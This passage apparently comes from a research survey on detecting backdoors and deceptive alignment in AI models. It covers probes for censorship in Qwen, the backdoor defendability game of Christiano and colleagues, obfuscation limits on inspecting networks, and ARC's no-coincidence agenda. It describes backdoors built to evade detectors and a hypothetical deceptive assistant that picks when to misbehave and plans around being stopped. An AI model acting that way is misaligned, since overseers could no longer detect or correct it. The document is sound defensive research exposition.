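A few tests use behavior that the researchers didn't plant. Some Chinese models avoid or distort politically sensitive subjects, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses 90 questions on such subjects to test probes that detect deception. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for similar censorship in Qwen2.5-7B by comparing it with its activation-matched copy. On a scale where 1 means that all the relevant prompts come first, their ranking scored 0.54 with one measure of the difference and 0.30 with another, compared with 0.16 for a random order. The method therefore detected the censorship, though only two of the 518 groups of prompts were relevant.

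Censorship is still much simpler than a plan to defy an operator. The model censors only on certain topics, so a clean trusted set is easy to collect. None of these experiments included a model that looks for a safe chance to defy its operator even on trusted inputs.

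## What computational hardness rules out and what it leaves possible

Existing detectors catch many of the backdoors that researchers have planted, but an attacker who knew how a detector worked might plant one that it misses. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked how well any detector could do against the best possible attacker. The answer depends on how much computing time the detector has and how complicated a function the attacker can use.

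They considered only detectors that judge an input as it arrives. Developers could instead inspect the finished model before anyone uses it, but cryptographers have planted a backdoor that no efficient inspection can detect. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes this 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues. A detector that sees the input has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether that input triggers the backdoor.

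### The attacker and the defender

Suppose the assistant's decision is a function that returns 1 for "stop" and 0 for "carry on". Let F be the class of functions the attacker may use, such as all networks of a certain size. The game goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and an original function, f, from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function, f\*, from F.
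4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary input from D, or f\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The backdoored function must change the answer on the trigger and almost nowhere else:

f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*), and P(f\*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on as many samples from D as time allows. Guessing wins half the time. The class F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

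The attacker can't choose the trigger, because that would make defense impossible. An attacker could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which was backdoored. The attacker also has to choose the original function f before seeing the trigger x\*. Otherwise f could contain an odd exception at x\*, and the attacker could create the "backdoored" function by removing it.

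The defender in the game has no independent knowledge of the right answer, whereas a real operator sometimes does, for example when a job is visibly running after an instruction to stop. The game therefore fits the harder cases, where the output alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, such as when a stolen diamond still appears on camera.

### Defense with unlimited computing time

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, suppose the functions return 1 for every number above some cutoff and 0 for the rest. They can give a single number either label, but they can't give 3 the label 1 and 5 the label 0, so their VC dimension is 1. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights.

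Write d for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence any defender can achieve is:

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The proof shows that a defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that an attacker can limit any defender to 1 − ½(d − 1)ε or 1/2, whichever is larger. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time, and no strategy can guarantee more than about 99.95%. With the same d, if the attacker may change one answer in 500, no strategy can guarantee better than guessing.

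The defender wins by learning the function again. With ε at one in a million, the defender collects about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function's answers, and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. There is at least an 80% chance that the original and backdoored functions agree on all 200,000, in which case the prediction rests only on the original's answers. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender reports a trigger.

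This looks promising for defending against deceptive alignment. If a deceptive model differed from an honest one on much more than 1/d of its inputs, it would probably misbehave often enough during training for training to correct it. So ε is probably small enough for defense to be possible in principle. But the Alignment Research Center doubts that this particular defense would work against deceptive alignment. A deceptive model chooses when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, so its trigger is not chosen at random. And if ordinary training made the assistant deceptive, fresh copies trained the same way might be deceptive too, and then they would not outvote it.

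Christiano and colleagues also analyze a defender that doesn't relearn anything. It randomly picks a function close to the suspect one, with closer functions more likely, and checks whether the two agree on the input. This works almost as well in the game. They consider it more promising for real backdoors, partly because it takes less computation and partly because it might also detect strange behavior that was already in the original function. (The detector in the previous section that makes small changes to a network's weights is similar in spirit.)

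### Defense in a reasonable time

The learning method in the main proof takes exponential time, so it would be too slow for a large network. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, for example as n² or n³. A class is efficiently defendable if an efficient detector can reach any desired confidence once ε is below some polynomial bound.

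Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the vote. Christiano and colleagues showed that the reverse is not true in general by constructing a class of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn but that is trivial to defend. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no similar function to switch to.

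Decision trees are a more natural example of a class that is easy to defend. A decision tree checks one part of the input at a time, and each result leads to another check or to a final answer, called a leaf. Suppose the assistant's input is a row of 20 switches, with every setting equally likely. The original tree checks only the first switch and stops the job if it is on.

The trigger is a random setting of all 20 switches. To plant the backdoor, the attacker can build a tree that compares each switch in turn with the trigger. The tree gives the ordinary answer at the first mismatch and the wrong answer if all 20 switches match. It is wrong on only one input in 1,048,576, so a few thousand random tests would almost certainly miss the backdoor. But the new tree makes 20 comparisons on the trigger, where the original tree would have answered after one, so a defender can detect the trigger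 by counting comparisons.

The attacker can't shorten the path much. Let a be the number of different switches that the original tree checks on the trigger, and b the number that the backdoored tree checks. Every input that matches the trigger on all these switches reaches the same two leaves, so its answer changes too. These inputs are at least 2^−(a+b) of the total, and the attacker may change at most ε, so:

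2^−(a+b) ≤ ε

Here a is 1 and ε is 2⁻²⁰, so b must be at least 19.

An original tree might also have some long paths, but few inputs follow them. In a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, the leaves that each receive no more than one input in 100,000 together receive at most 1% of inputs. A defender can therefore flag every input that reaches such a leaf. Reaching one takes at least 17 different questions. With 99% confidence, this method catches any backdoor that changes fewer than one answer in ten billion. The check takes no longer than running the tree once, though the proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

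Christiano and colleagues call this defense mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer, without running the function on any other input. They hope a similar defense could detect the mechanism by which a deceptive model concludes that it is no longer in training. That mechanism would be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs, regardless of how the trigger arose.

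Defense becomes much harder for even slightly richer functions, such as formulas built from AND and OR gates. A natural defense would check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a simple formula on only one input, the trigger, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination at least an eighth of the time. When the same formula is rewritten in another form, one part turns on only for a tiny fraction of inputs, including the trigger. A monitor for unusual activations could fail in the same way if a network spreads a rare condition over many ordinary-looking steps. Christiano and colleagues left open whether formulas in general are efficiently defendable.

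### When the finished code hides how it works

For general circuits, the answer is no. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues proved that circuits of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable, given two standard cryptographic assumptions. For inputs of n bits and any polynomial p(n), no efficient detector can guarantee winning with probability:

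1/2 + 1/p(n)

So an efficient detector can do only negligibly better than guessing, even when the two functions differ only on the trigger and the defender has the entire circuit and is looking at the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game, so the circuit contains enough information, but it is hard to extract efficiently.

The first assumption is that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before but is harder to understand. For example, one program might sum the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. After indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient observer can tell which method the original program used. The same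 is true of any two programs of equal size that give the same output on every input. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

This limits what anyone can learn by inspecting a finished network. "The assistant does not plan around being stopped" is a rule about how the assistant works inside. Suppose two assistants always produce the same outputs, but one stops because its operator said so and the other because it has worked out that stopping serves its goal. If someone obfuscated both, no efficient inspection could tell them apart. In the worst case, then, inspecting a finished network may reveal nothing about its workings beyond what its inputs and outputs already imply. Michael Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center concludes that ordinary mechanistic analysis would be hopeless against a network deliberately obfuscated this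 way.

### Networks that nobody set out to obfuscate

Ordinary networks come from gradient descent, and nothing in that process calls for a cryptographic obfuscator. The Alignment Research Center thinks training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuits in the proof. It considers informal obfuscation much more plausible, since people still can't read most of what happens inside a trained network. The theorem means that no inspection method can work on every possible network, though it isn't evidence that the assistant hides anything. Anyone proposing a method therefore needs a reason to expect it to work on the networks that training actually produces.

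Developers also have more information than the defender in the game. In the proof, the attacker relies on a secret key, and a defender who had that key could detect the trigger easily. Developers who train a network themselves have access to the whole training process, including the data, and ARC hopes this information can substitute for the key.

ARC plans to watch training and record new structure as it enters the weights. Whenever the model learns something, the estimator that predicts its behavior would learn it too. Winer's overview gives the example of a model that discovers a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If the model later planned to use that chemical to cause harm, the estimator would already have the fact needed to recognize the danger. Recording such facts one at a time might be feasible even though cryptography suggests that extracting them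 all from the finished weights could be infeasible.

Nobody yet knows how to write such a record. Winer considers AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the network, so a very short program describes it completely. But running that program means repeating the training. Winer speculates that a useful record might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

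The plan also requires observing training from the start. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi considers a company that trained its base model years earlier and is now only refining it. Matolcsi's understanding in 2025 was that this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. Even for training observed from the start, no theorem shows that observation would be enough. ARC has suggested studying a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation, but the 2024 results don't cover it.

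### Estimates that only have to be good enough

Even without obfuscation, calculating the exact probability that an arbitrary function returns 1 is at least NP-hard. An efficient method would therefore also solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The Alignment Research Center uses one of these problems, 3-SAT, to show how an estimate could still be useful.

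Suppose the assistant misbehaves whenever its input, a row of switches, satisfies all of 100 conditions. Each condition has a form like "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 12 is on", which a random input satisfies with probability 7/8. Treating the conditions as independent gives:

(7/8)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000016

If someone drew up the conditions at random, this estimate is exactly the average probability over all the lists they might have drawn up, so it is reasonable even if nobody can calculate the true probability for this particular list. But if "switch 1 is on" appears in every condition, at least half of all inputs satisfy the whole list. The estimate is then too low by a factor of over 300,000, though anyone who noticed the pattern could correct it.

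ARC wants to estimate a network's behavior in the same way, by first treating the weights as random and then correcting for all the structure that training added. Training produced that structure with limited computation. ARC takes this as a sign that a parallel process using a similar amount of computation could find the structure and update the estimate.

As in the earlier example with 20 features, the estimate only has to be accurate enough to separate deceptive models from benign ones. This addresses the hardness of exact estimation but not obfuscation. The theorem about circuits already rules out an efficient defender that can reliably tell two cases apart. If a network were obfuscated, even a rough estimate would probably require the record of its training.

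### Does every surprising pattern have a reason?

That record is useful only if the network's behavior has an explanation and finding it doesn't take too much computation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes these as ARC's two big bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation.

This idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose no-coincidence principle holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π. But if 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof.

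The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. A circuit C takes and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

If C behaved like a random shuffle of its inputs, property P would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about:

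(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

When n is 10, over a million inputs end in ten zeros, and by chance about 1,024 of them should produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. The probability that none does is roughly one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns final zeros into ones, which is the kind of reason the conjecture requires.

The conjecture is that some efficient checker, V, can recognize all such reasons. V reads a circuit and an advice string, π, and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length must make V accept. V must also reject 99% of random circuits, whatever the advice. Unlike a proof checker, V may accept a circuit that has some suggestive structure but lacks the property.

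This leniency makes the conjecture much easier to believe. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt this. However, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that a slightly weakened version, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. The Alignment Research Center said that if the conjecture proved false, it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

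Matolcsi's most awkward potential counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which holds that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but in 2025 Matolcsi reported that people at ARC had found no simple argument for it. ARC's principle therefore committed it to the view that the conjecture was false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed. The example shows how hard the principle would be to refute, because someone can always reply that the explanation is still undiscovered.

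### Can anyone find the reason cheaply enough?

Christiano's second bet is that explaining a behavior is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behavior, so perhaps it could find the explanations too, once researchers know how to set up the search. The history of mathematics is encouraging, but people mostly notice patterns simple enough for people to think about, so that history may not apply to a network with a trillion weights.

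Obfuscation shows how the first bet can hold while the second fails. The original program and the steps that scrambled it still explain what the scrambled program does. Scrambling takes little computation, but someone who has only the finished version may be unable to recover that explanation in any feasible time. The second bet therefore has a much better chance if the search for explanations runs alongside training.

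Other research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's main reasons are urgent needs, such as investigating recent misbehavior by AI models, so the shift isn't strong evidence that full explanation is impossible. But it leaves fewer people working on ARC's approach.

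In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls the first bet "very likely" to be true and puts the second at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC's most ambitious goals a lower chance, about 10%, because they also include handling real-world data and making the estimates accurate enough, all before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. Matolcsi recalled in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance. Matolcsi put the chance at about 0%, while admitting that this might sound overconfident.

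Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself, even if the method works on small networks. If ARC fails, he sees "a significant probability" that it will find out within six to twelve months.

According to the 2026 reply to Matolcsi, which he evidently also wrote, any failure would probably show up in purely computational settings, such as a network working with a Python interpreter, where ARC no longer accepts any fact as unexplained. In one such test, ARC would be given a chess network and a particular opponent, and should be able to calculate from their workings how much losing a queen reduces the network's chance of winning. The calculation would have to be more accurate than an estimate from playing a set of games.
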